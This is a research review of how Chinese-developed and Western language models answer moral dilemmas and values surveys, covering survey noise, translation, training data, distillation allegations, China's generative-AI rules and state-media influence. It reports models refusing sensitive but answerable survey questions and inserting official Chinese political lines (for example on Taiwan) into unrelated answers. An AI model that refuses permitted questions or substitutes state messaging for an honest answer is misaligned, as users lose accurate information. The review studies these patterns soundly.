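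Both DeepSeek and the Western models were stricter on the institutional dilemmas in Mandarin than in English, and DeepSeek's ratings fell further. DeepSeek was again stricter than the Western models on these dilemmas in the second experiment, but its greater leniency about interpersonal wrongs did not recur. In that experiment, a randomly chosen Western rating of a Mandarin institutional dilemma was higher than a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating 16 percentage points more often than it was lower. In English, the difference was 5 points.

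DeepSeek's strictness is hard to interpret because the comparison pools bribery with protest and whistleblowing. Most people disapprove of bribery, but a model's harsh ratings of banned demonstrations may reflect its developer's political restrictions. DeepSeek and GPT-4o also refused to rate some of the Mandarin institutional dilemmas, which could bias the averages.

The study mainly tested whether models' answers in a language reflect the institutions of the countries that speak it. Chinese was the clearest exception to that pattern. Of the nine language communities, Denmark and China were the furthest apart on corruption, rule of law and press freedom, yet the models' ratings in Danish and Mandarin were nearly the same on dilemmas that did not specify the state of the institutions. On those dilemmas, the correlation between institutional distance and differences in ratings was a weak 0.16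 across all nine languages and 0.52 without Chinese. The second figure is tentative because Chinese was excluded after the data had been seen. Still, the similarity between the Danish and Mandarin ratings does not suggest that Mandarin brings out a specifically Chinese view of institutions.

### Six languages

Testing a model only in English and Chinese can't show whether its verdict changes because the dilemma is in Chinese or because it isn't in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version covers 13 models with freely available weights, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The models judged whether actions were permissible, and the researchers scored their agreement with human labels from 0 to 1.

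English and Chinese verdicts differed in 21 percent of cases on dilemmas from English sources and 18 percent on CMoralEval. These figures are close to Li's flip rates, although the models, translations and most of the dilemmas are different. The gap between English and Chinese was not unusually large compared with other language pairs, and on CMoralEval no other pair produced more similar verdicts.

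On CMoralEval, agreement with Chinese annotators was highest when the prompts were in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese. If prompting in Chinese brought out Chinese norms, agreement should have been highest in Chinese. This is a weak test, though, because guessing would score about 0.51 if permissible and impermissible actions were equally common.

UniMoral, a fourth source of dilemmas, avoids translation by collecting scenarios and judgements separately from speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models matched English speakers better than Chinese speakers even when each group supplied its own dilemmas. But the dilemmas differ between languages, so the gap may be partly because the Chinese ones were harder or divided people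 more.

The results give no sign that Qwen, a Chinese-developed model, has an advantage in Chinese. On the six tests with English-language labels, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese, a larger drop than that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 0.86 and 0.81. Farid and colleagues found that Qwen's main approach was to weigh consequences for overall well-being in every language except Hindi, where duties came first. Its reasoning in Chinese did not particularly emphasize harmony or the collective.

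### Is it like a bilingual person's shift?

People's moral judgements can also change with language. Bilingual people are often more willing to accept harm to one person for the greater good when they consider a dilemma in a language they learned later, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. Proposed explanations are that a foreign language arouses less emotion or that it makes people think more deliberately.

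The parallel that Li and colleagues suggest with their models is loose. Excusing a narrator who quarrels with relatives differs from choosing the greater good, and a utilitarian judge could well be harsher on someone who caused needless suffering. The second explanation also fits poorly with the models' Chinese reasoning, which is shorter.

In people, the effect depends on which language is foreign. A Chinese native speaker would be expected to change when using English, and an American when using Chinese, so a switch from English to Chinese should move the two groups in opposite directions. Most Chinese-developed and Western models move in the same direction. This could still fit the human pattern if English were in effect the first language of both groups of models, but then any other language should have a similar effect. Farid's results do not show this, at least for Qwen3.5-27B, which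 became less focused on consequences in Hindi.

### Is leniency a Chinese norm?

In Li's experiments, a "lenient" verdict is one that sides with the narrator, even when the narrator is the stricter party. In the shower story, that means upholding a restriction on guests, and in the platform story, it means approving the deletion of other people's posts. A fall in "wrong" verdicts therefore doesn't show that a model has become more tolerant, or that it has moved towards or away from any society's values.

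The available human answers don't support the idea that the shift is towards Chinese norms. In the Chinese answer key for the CMoralEval stories, 50 percent of narrators are in the wrong. The 13 models judge an average of 33 percent to be in the wrong in English and 29 percent in Chinese, so the Chinese versions move them slightly further from the key. But Li and colleagues adapted both the stories and the key from multiple-choice questions, so the 50 percent may reflect how they built the set more than how severely Chinese people judge.

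The Reddit stories have a similar gap, since there are no Chinese verdicts on them and no American verdicts on the Chinese stories. Forum users judged 54 percent of the narrators to be in the wrong, but about half of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States, and its commenters are not a representative sample of any country. Without both groups' answers to the same story, one can't tell whether a Chinese norm would make the verdict harsher or more lenient.

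A better test would give the same stories to representative samples of Chinese people in Chinese and Americans in English. Suppose 60 percent of Americans and 30 percent of Chinese people blame the narrator of one story, and the figures are reversed for another. A model that adopts Chinese norms in Chinese should become more lenient on the first story and harsher on the second, while one that is more lenient in Chinese generally would become more lenient on both. Randomly assigning bilingual participants to one language would show how much of the human difference comes from language alone.

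The stable priorities and lower baseline in Li's results look more like general leniency. But about a third of the Reddit verdicts that changed with Chinese reasoning became harsher, and Chinese readers' judgements would be needed to show whether they are also harsher on those stories.

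## How far can a model's survey answers be trusted?

A model's survey answers can usually show which way it leans, but they seldom establish its exact position or its rank among similar models. The answers can change when a researcher rewords the prompt, reverses the order of the options or asks again, even if the language stays the same. Some models also refuse to answer the questions on which societies differ most. A model's answers also only weakly predict what it chooses in concrete situations, although the same is true of people.

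### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much noise there was in each model's answers to the ten map questions. For every pair of a model and a question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary by chance when it is asked the question ten times with the same prompt. The second measures how much they vary across 30 versions of the instruction, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The third measures how much the models' average answers vary from model to model. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models, so asking once can't reliably show that this model differs from the others.

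Yi-6B's answers about national pride, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a standard deviation of 0.82 across random runs and 0.56 across rewordings. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.70. The noise from reruns and rewordings combined was therefore about twice the signal, which is the spread between models ((0.82 + 0.56)/0.70 = 1.97).

Three of the 120 pairs have no ratio because of refusals. The ratio is above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs, and above 2 in 14 of those 49. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

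| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |

The four Chinese-developed models have ratios above 1 on 18 of 40 questions (45 percent), and the seven Western ones on 27 of 68 (40 percent). Noisy answers are therefore about as common in the Western models as in the Chinese-developed ones. Larger models give them too, and GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version. Claude's ratios are minimums because the researchers could not vary its random runs.

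Changing only the tone of the instruction can move a model far on the map. The combative version, for example, adds that the model should answer directly and decisively. Such changes moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about the distance between some countries, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral prompts used for the published positions are unlikely to have caused the lean towards self-expression.

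### What the noise does to Yi's position

Given these ratios, Yi-6B's position near GPT-4o on the map looks much less informative, since only its answers about respect for authority have a ratio below 1. But the ratio describes a single answer, while the published position averages ten wordings with random variation switched off. If only the noise from rewording is counted, Yi's noise exceeds the spread between models on two questions, happiness and post-materialism. Both mainly affect the horizontal axis.

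Yi probably leans towards self-expression in all three tones. Its horizontal coordinate is 3.28, and no model in the panel moved further with tone than Mistral did, so Yi would stay at 0.87 or higher. The claim that Yi is nearer to GPT-4o than Qwen2.5-7B is can't be relied on, because it depends on a difference of about 0.3 units.

### Weaknesses of the ratio

The ratio depends on which models are in the panel. Qwen2.5-7B's noise on national pride is 0.98 points, which gives a ratio of 1.41. If the standard deviation of the panel's averages were 1 instead of 0.70, the ratio would be 0.98 and the same answers would pass. If all the models gave nearly the same average answer, almost any noise would raise the ratio above 1, even though their agreement might be the most reliable finding in the data. With only twelve models, the spread between them is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so ratios near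 1 could fall on either side of the cutoff.

Adding the two kinds of noise is a deliberately strict choice. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Recalculating the published figures this way leaves about 37 pairs above 1 instead of 49. Yi-6B still fails on eight questions, while Qwen2.5-7B no longer fails on any.

When comparing models with China, the gap between countries' average answers matters more than the gap between models. Suppose Chinese respondents average 3 on the homosexuality question and Americans average 6. Yi-6B's combined noise on that question is about 3.5 points, so a single answer could easily fall near either country's average. Qwen2.5-7B's combined noise is about 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish the two averages.

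A low ratio also doesn't show that an answer expresses a value. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same answer in every usable run and rewording on seven of the ten questions, yet its position is off the top of the map. A model that always picked the first option would be perfectly stable too. A low ratio can also occur when answers are unstable. On homosexuality, 25 of 29 rewordings gave a different rating from the first one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its ratio is only 0.57 because the models differ so much from one another on this question.

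### Refusals remove the most informative questions

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B were left off the map because of questions about homosexuality, abortion and national pride, which are among those on which societies differ most. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 29 sensitive questions. Those about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate, at 42 percent, and nearly every model trained to follow instructions refused items that use the 1-to-10 "justifiable" scale.

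People skip far fewer questions than language models do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that the median respondent to the European Social Survey answered all 47 questions about values. The two questions that people skipped most, at 14.9 and 13.2 percent, were each refused completely by at least one language model.

A single missing answer can create a false difference between countries' models. If Haslett and colleagues had scored each model only on the questions it answered, a Chinese-developed model that refused only the question on homosexuality would have appeared about 0.037 less American, which is more than the difference they found between Chinese and American models. They avoided this by excluding such models, but the remaining models may be those that answer sensitive questions more readily.

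The other remedies also have drawbacks. Filling in the middle of the scale records a moderate opinion that the model never gave. Rewording the question can make its answers less reliable, as Nguyen and Ahmad found when they asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

How often a model refuses to answer can depend on the persona it is given. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B played 627 women answering a survey about abortion. The model refused at least once in three runs for 75 percent of the women whose race was "Other" and 8 percent of the white women. The test included no nationality personas, but a comparison between a Chinese and an American persona could also be missing more answers for one than for the other.

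### Bare numbers and missing options

Haslett and colleagues, like Nguyen and Ahmad, told their models to reply with only a number or an option. This makes scoring easy, but a 5 on a ten-point scale may be a moderate view, a guess or a non-answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud report in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that 40 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers to direct survey questions were a 5 or a 6 out of 10.

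In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much question format affects a model's answers. They put 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, varying only the order of the options and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. None of the five models is Chinese-developed, and China is not one of the countries.

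Qwen's answers also depend on how the questions are presented. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) put 206 World Values Survey questions to several model families, including four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3B to 72B. The tests varied the prompt style, reversed the option labels and replaced letters with numbers. These changes affected the results of all three methods used to read a model's answer, which ranged from the probability of a single letter to freely written text. Larger models' answers varied less, which is another reason to prefer Haslett's evidence on Qwen2.5-72B over map positions from models of 7B or less.

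A model may express a preference only because the survey has no neutral option. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries, it favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values, and the models did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B mostly answered "depends", but a forced choice would have recorded a firm ranking.

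### Can models be steered, and do results carry over?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model can reliably answer as people from a named country would. With one prompt, the distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people from two different countries. With a prompt the researchers had optimised, it was 1.94 times that average. By this measure, a model is a worse substitute for a country's people than the people of another country are.

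This probably exaggerates the failure because, like the map, it compares one consistent respondent with the average of many people. In other studies, a persona helps on average, though unevenly.

In their last test, Khan and colleagues checked whether results on a few topics carry over to others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the six. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance, both for the human scores and for models imitating those countries. A model that resembles Americans on 19 "justifiable" items therefore may not resemble them on work, trust or the role of government.

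### Translation and ageing data

Translation adds another source of error, and some researchers avoid it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) kept its first WVS benchmark in English because machine translation might change the meaning of the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad also used only English, so their ratios don't show how stable Qwen or Yi would be in Chinese.

A good translation need not change a model's answers much, however. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 40 Schwartz portraits in English and in a validated Chinese version. The Chinese-developed models were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6. Each model's scores on the ten values correlated at 0.95 or higher between the two languages. Correlation ignores any overall rise or fall in the ratings, and averaging several portraits per value hides changes in single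 answers. Still, the result suggests that the large differences between languages on Hofstede's questions come partly from that questionnaire's formulas.

When Farid and colleagues gave models the older moral foundations questionnaire in Chinese, the models scored comparatively high on all five foundations. Those scores could just as easily reflect a tendency to agree with statements in Chinese as a broad moral concern. Farid and colleagues treat the questionnaire as a supplementary check, not direct evidence of a model's values.

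The human answers are also years older than many of the models. If acceptance of homosexuality in China has kept growing since the 2018 survey, comparing models with those answers overstates how far they are from today's Chinese public. The survey's age can't explain differences between two models compared with the same survey.

### Do survey answers predict what a model chooses?

Shen and colleagues wrote everyday situations to match the survey questions. In one about the importance of family, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. If a model's survey answers carry over to such situations, one that rates family as very important should also rate preparing the room higher. Most correlations between survey answers and ratings of the actions were only 0.1 to 0.3. The highest correlations,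 for Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, were about 0.4 with one of the three scoring methods.

Huang and colleagues found much the same with larger models. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten models choose among four actions at a time, each reflecting a different Schwartz value. The models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.32 with the values shown in their choices, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

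The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, whether Chinese-developed or American. If DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o answered the questionnaire differently, one could therefore infer almost nothing about how their advice differs. But the models may have agreed partly because some options were simply better. In one case, a mother is upset that her former partner will introduce their son to his new girlfriend. Whatever one's values, proposing a calm talk about the parents' earlier agreement is sensible advice, and more so than appealing to family traditions. The American participants' average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that the options differed in quality, but there were no Chinese participants.

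The match between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on the test format. Mahajan and colleagues compared models' rankings of 16 values with their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank two values that it treated as equal. A weak correlation can therefore come from forcing a model to rank values it has no firm ranking of. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices were left.

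People have the same gap between general values and particular choices. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. So even a model that matched the Chinese WVS average perfectly might give advice that Chinese people would not endorse.

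### The map questions as scenarios

Dang, Kieu and Masud turned the ten map questions into 600 short dilemmas and used half of them for testing. For the question about how important religion is, one dilemma is whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers read the probabilities the model gives to options A and B instead of having it write an answer, so it can't refuse. They tested one Chinese-developed model, Qwen3-4B, along with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

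All three models leaned further towards secular and self-expression values in the dilemmas than in direct questions, so survey wording alone doesn't explain Qwen's lean. The size of the shift is less certain because the method converts probabilities to the survey's scale. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.9 scores 9.1 out of 10, even if its written answer would express only a mild preference.

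To check the dilemmas, the researchers had 65 Vietnamese people answer both the survey questions and the dilemmas. They report a significant link on six of the ten questions, but one of the six, trust, has a correlation of −0.30, which seems to mean that more trusting people more often chose the distrustful option. Only one of the five questions behind the horizontal axis, homosexuality, has a clear link in the expected direction, compared with four of the five behind the vertical axis. The check is therefore weaker on the horizontal axis, where Chinese-developed models are furthest from China. It also doesn't show whether the models' own survey answers predict their choices in the dilemmas.

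### Which findings hold up?

The lean towards self-expression is the most robust finding about the map. It appears in small models from 2024 and in the newer ones The Economist tested, with both survey questions and dilemmas. The three Qwen2.5 models and Yi-6B also stay on the self-expression side in all three tones.

The closer match with Americans on the 19 "justifiable" items also holds in both languages and with a Chinese persona. Answers on the MFQ-2 lean the same way, but the size of the lean is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were closer to Americans on Hofstede's questions, regardless of language and persona.

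Most of the more detailed claims depend on how the models were tested. Chinese-developed models appeared to accept hierarchy in ratings but not in free text, and preferences for the young over the old changed with the scenario. Which model is closest to GPT-4o on the map also depends on the set-up, as does the small difference between Chinese-developed and American models on the WVS.

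## Why would a model built in China answer like an American?

The most likely reasons are training on English-language web text and post-training methods that Chinese and American developers share. Copying from American models may add to the effect. How much each contributes is uncertain because developers keep most of their data and methods secret. China's rules on generative AI mainly affect political answers. They are strict about Taiwan and the Communist Party but barely cover divorce, sex or belief in God.

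### English text on the web

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and picks up attitudes from that text. Tunguz puts the English share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, at 46 percent. Haslett and colleagues suggest that developers need so much text that their models absorb English speakers' values, wherever the company is based.

Training text can change answers to the map questions. Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931, rates God as extremely important and answers that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", according to an Economist article quoted by Why Evolution Is True. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) also points to training text. It describes models overwriting the values in a text along predictable cultural lines before extensive fine-tuning and safety training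 could have taught them to.

If the language mix were the main cause, models trained on more Chinese text should answer more like Chinese people. Few developers disclose the data needed to test this. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes DeepSeek V3.2's training data as predominantly Chinese and English but doesn't give the split, and Haslett and colleagues note that DeepSeek keeps its training data private despite presenting itself as open source. The survey comparisons don't report the Chinese share of the training data for Qwen, GLM, Baichuan or Yi either.

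In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model, which is indirect evidence that a model draws mainly on text in the language of the question.

But Chinese prompts close only part of the gap with Chinese respondents, so English text can't fully explain the gap unless it also shapes the answers in Chinese. Chinese web text may also not represent China's population. If younger, better-educated people write more of it, a model could learn from Chinese text and still be more accepting of homosexuality and divorce than the survey average.

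### Copying from American models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Haslett and colleagues cite OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek distilled GPT models, along with anecdotes of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4.

More accusations followed in 2026. Anthropic alleged that Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). OpenAI then accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the US agencies'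 claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Even if every allegation is true, the student models may not have acquired their teachers' values. Haslett and colleagues raise such a transfer only as a possibility. DeepSeek R1 sits beside GPT-4o on The Economist's map, which fits the idea, but two models trained on similar text could also end up close together. Copying also wouldn't explain why the American teachers lean the way they do.

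The closest evidence on inheritance comes from Japan. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to four models that Japanese companies had made by training Qwen models further on Japanese text. Two never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 and 36 percent of the questions. One of the latter two still answered that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China.

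A model's positions can therefore survive retraining by another company, though they don't always. But the Japanese companies started from Qwen's parameters, whereas a distilled model learns only from another model's output, so it may pick up less. DeepSeek and Kimi may have learned from American models, but they answer differently on Taiwan, so later training can evidently replace some of what a model learns this way.

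### Training for harmlessness

During post-training, developers commonly reward answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues point out that harm is the opposite of care, the moral foundation that Americans and the models put first but Chinese participants did not. If this training explains why the models put care first, Chinese-developed and American models should rate it equally highly, and in the study they did.

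Training a model to be harmless only partly explains why it answers the World Values Survey like an American. A model that regards hitting a child as harmful and a same-sex relationship as harmless will rate both much as Americans do. Someone who thinks same-sex relationships damage the family would apply the same principle and reach a different answer. The training therefore leads to American answers only if the people or models judging the responses have a fairly liberal idea of harm.

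Kirgis suggests that training models to be honest might also explain why they judge disloyalty more leniently than people do. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, for example when an employee could cover for their company. In his data, models from the same developer tend to group together. This is consistent with an effect of post-training, but his design can't show at which stage the differences arise.

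A direct test would compare a base model, which has only had pre-training, with its post-trained version. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) did this for conflicts between local custom and personal preference. In one scenario, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. The post-trained Qwen-3-4B and DeepSeek-7B-Chat mostly followed the custom, and France's Mistral-7B did so even more rigidly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often.

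Post-training made Qwen slightly more willing to allow the preference and DeepSeek less willing. So, at least among small models, post-training doesn't push all Chinese-developed ones towards individual choice. But the scenarios are mostly about etiquette and everyday customs, and the same training could affect answers about abortion or religion differently.

### One developer, different models

DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis on The Economist's map, although the same company made both under the same national rules. Tunguz attributes such differences to post-training choices. Developers sometimes choose a model's values deliberately. He notes, for example, that Anthropic draws on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Claude's principles.

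A large gap needn't be deliberate, however. Alibaba had no obvious reason to make Qwen2.5-3B so much more secular than Qwen2.5-7B. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that a model's apparent culture depends at least as much on the survey method as on its training data. Some of the gap between R1 and V4 Flash may also come from the method.

Nearly all the models lean towards self-expression. Random errors would scatter them in both directions, so noise cannot easily explain this pattern, and neither can separate decisions by each company. Haslett and colleagues think it more likely that the Chinese companies used the available data and standard training methods than that they chose liberal values on purpose.

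### What China's rules cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies. Article 4 requires these services to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony, equality and patriotism. It also prohibits content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic discrimination, obscenity and false information.

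*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the government enforces this. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China audits companies and can fine them or shut them down.

A technical standard from February 2024 turns the principles into a test. Ito and Takaguchi list its main thresholds:

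- Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful.
- At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, from a bank of at least 2,000 questions.
- A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer.

The official question bank isn't fully public because companies write their own, but a state standards institute and Fudan University published a model set of 2,100 questions in August 2024. The table shows what that set covers.

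| Category | Questions | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 700 | Overthrowing the government, dividing the country, terrorism, violence and pornography |
| Discrimination | 540 | Ethnicity, faith, gender, age, health |
| Other people's rights | 420 | Defamation, privacy, physical and mental health |
| Commercial violations | 300 | Trade secrets, intellectual property, unfair competition |
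| Unreliable content | 140 | Claims that contradict scientific common sense |

None of these categories covers whether divorce, abortion or casual sex is justifiable, or how much God should matter in a person's life. A model could rate homosexuality at 1 or at 10 and still pass under them. Ito and Takaguchi compare the sections after the first to the ethical filters of Western models. The rules on gender and faith may even encourage the tolerant answers that count as self-expression on other surveys.

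The phrase "core socialist values" suggests a broader moral programme than the standard tests for. The test checks whether a model avoids forbidden content, which it can do without sharing the average Chinese citizen's views on family life.

### Strict on Taiwan, relaxed about marriage

Chinese-developed models do differ from American ones on politics. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused at most 2.8 percent.

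The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain it. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this timing doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins could also have made it more open.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of four newer models in April 2026. CEIAS asked each model the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from cuisine to political opposition. Claude then judged whether material about China, often in official language, had replaced the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers where this happened, excluding questions about Taiwan.

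| Model | Policy on Taiwan, English | Ten most sensitive topics, English | Ten most sensitive topics, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81 | 35 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 | 41 | 83 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 86 | about 14 | about 14 |
| GLM-5 | 42 | 8 | 62 |

All four models answered normally when asked about the cuisine, geography, history and education of other countries, but questions about Taiwan could lead to political replies. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

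The exact percentages are tentative because CEIAS ran each question once per language and used a service that passes requests to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions. But the contrast between topics is far too large for these limitations to explain.

The moral results look very different. DeepSeek sided with the American models on same-sex marriage, and Haslett's Chinese-developed models were, if anything, relatively more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. If the rules had given these models a general Chinese outlook, homosexuality should have been one of the first topics to show it.

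The survey questions used for the map and the "justifiable" items also don't cover Taiwan or the Communist Party, so they miss some of the rules' effect. Refusals may hide more of that effect, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because most Chinese-developed models answered the items on sex and family, and their answers leaned American.

### State media and the language of the prompt

Governments can also influence models without regulating them, by filling the web with their own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). Their results offer a partial explanation of why a model's answers change with the language of the prompt.

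The researchers first collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages, for long passages that overlapped with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would miss most of the material.

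Commercial models seem to have learned from such text too. When the researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of typical state-media phrases, the models completed 3 to 10 percent of them correctly. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that current models complete substantially more of them.

To test cause and effect, the team further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese prompts more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the most scripted news called China a democracy.

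The next two studies tested commercial models for the same pattern. GPT-3.5 answered 70 political questions about China in both languages, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions on other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced similar results.

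Finally, the team compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the mechanism isn't unique to China. State media can also make up a far larger share of the web in smaller languages, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

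All the commercial models in these studies were American, so a model can become more favourable to Beijing in Chinese without a Chinese developer or Chinese regulation. But the experiments measured attitudes to governments and leaders, and don't show that state media makes a model less accepting of divorce or more lenient towards the narrator of a family quarrel. Ordinary Chinese writing could cause those shifts, as could the way a model interprets a question in Chinese.

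### Which causes can the evidence separate?

Political restrictions are the easiest to distinguish from the other causes, because their effects depend heavily on the topic. Pan and Xu also compared languages. Every model they could test in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as expected if censored or state-influenced training text played a part. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-developed and other models, so training text alone is a poor explanation for the refusals.

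English text, copied answers and post-training are much harder to separate as explanations for the American lean on moral questions. Each would make Chinese-developed and American models resemble each other, and one developer may use all three. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes a similar problem with regional differences, since a developer's location affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies at once.

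Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a base model on extra Chinese text about family and religion, as Waight and colleagues did with political news, and repeat the World Values Survey questions. They could also post-train identical copies of a model on the preferences of Chinese and American raters, or distil them from teacher models that answer the survey differently. If the answers about homosexuality, for instance, changed only with the raters' nationality, a larger share of Chinese web text would do little to bring a model closer to Chinese opinion on that subject.
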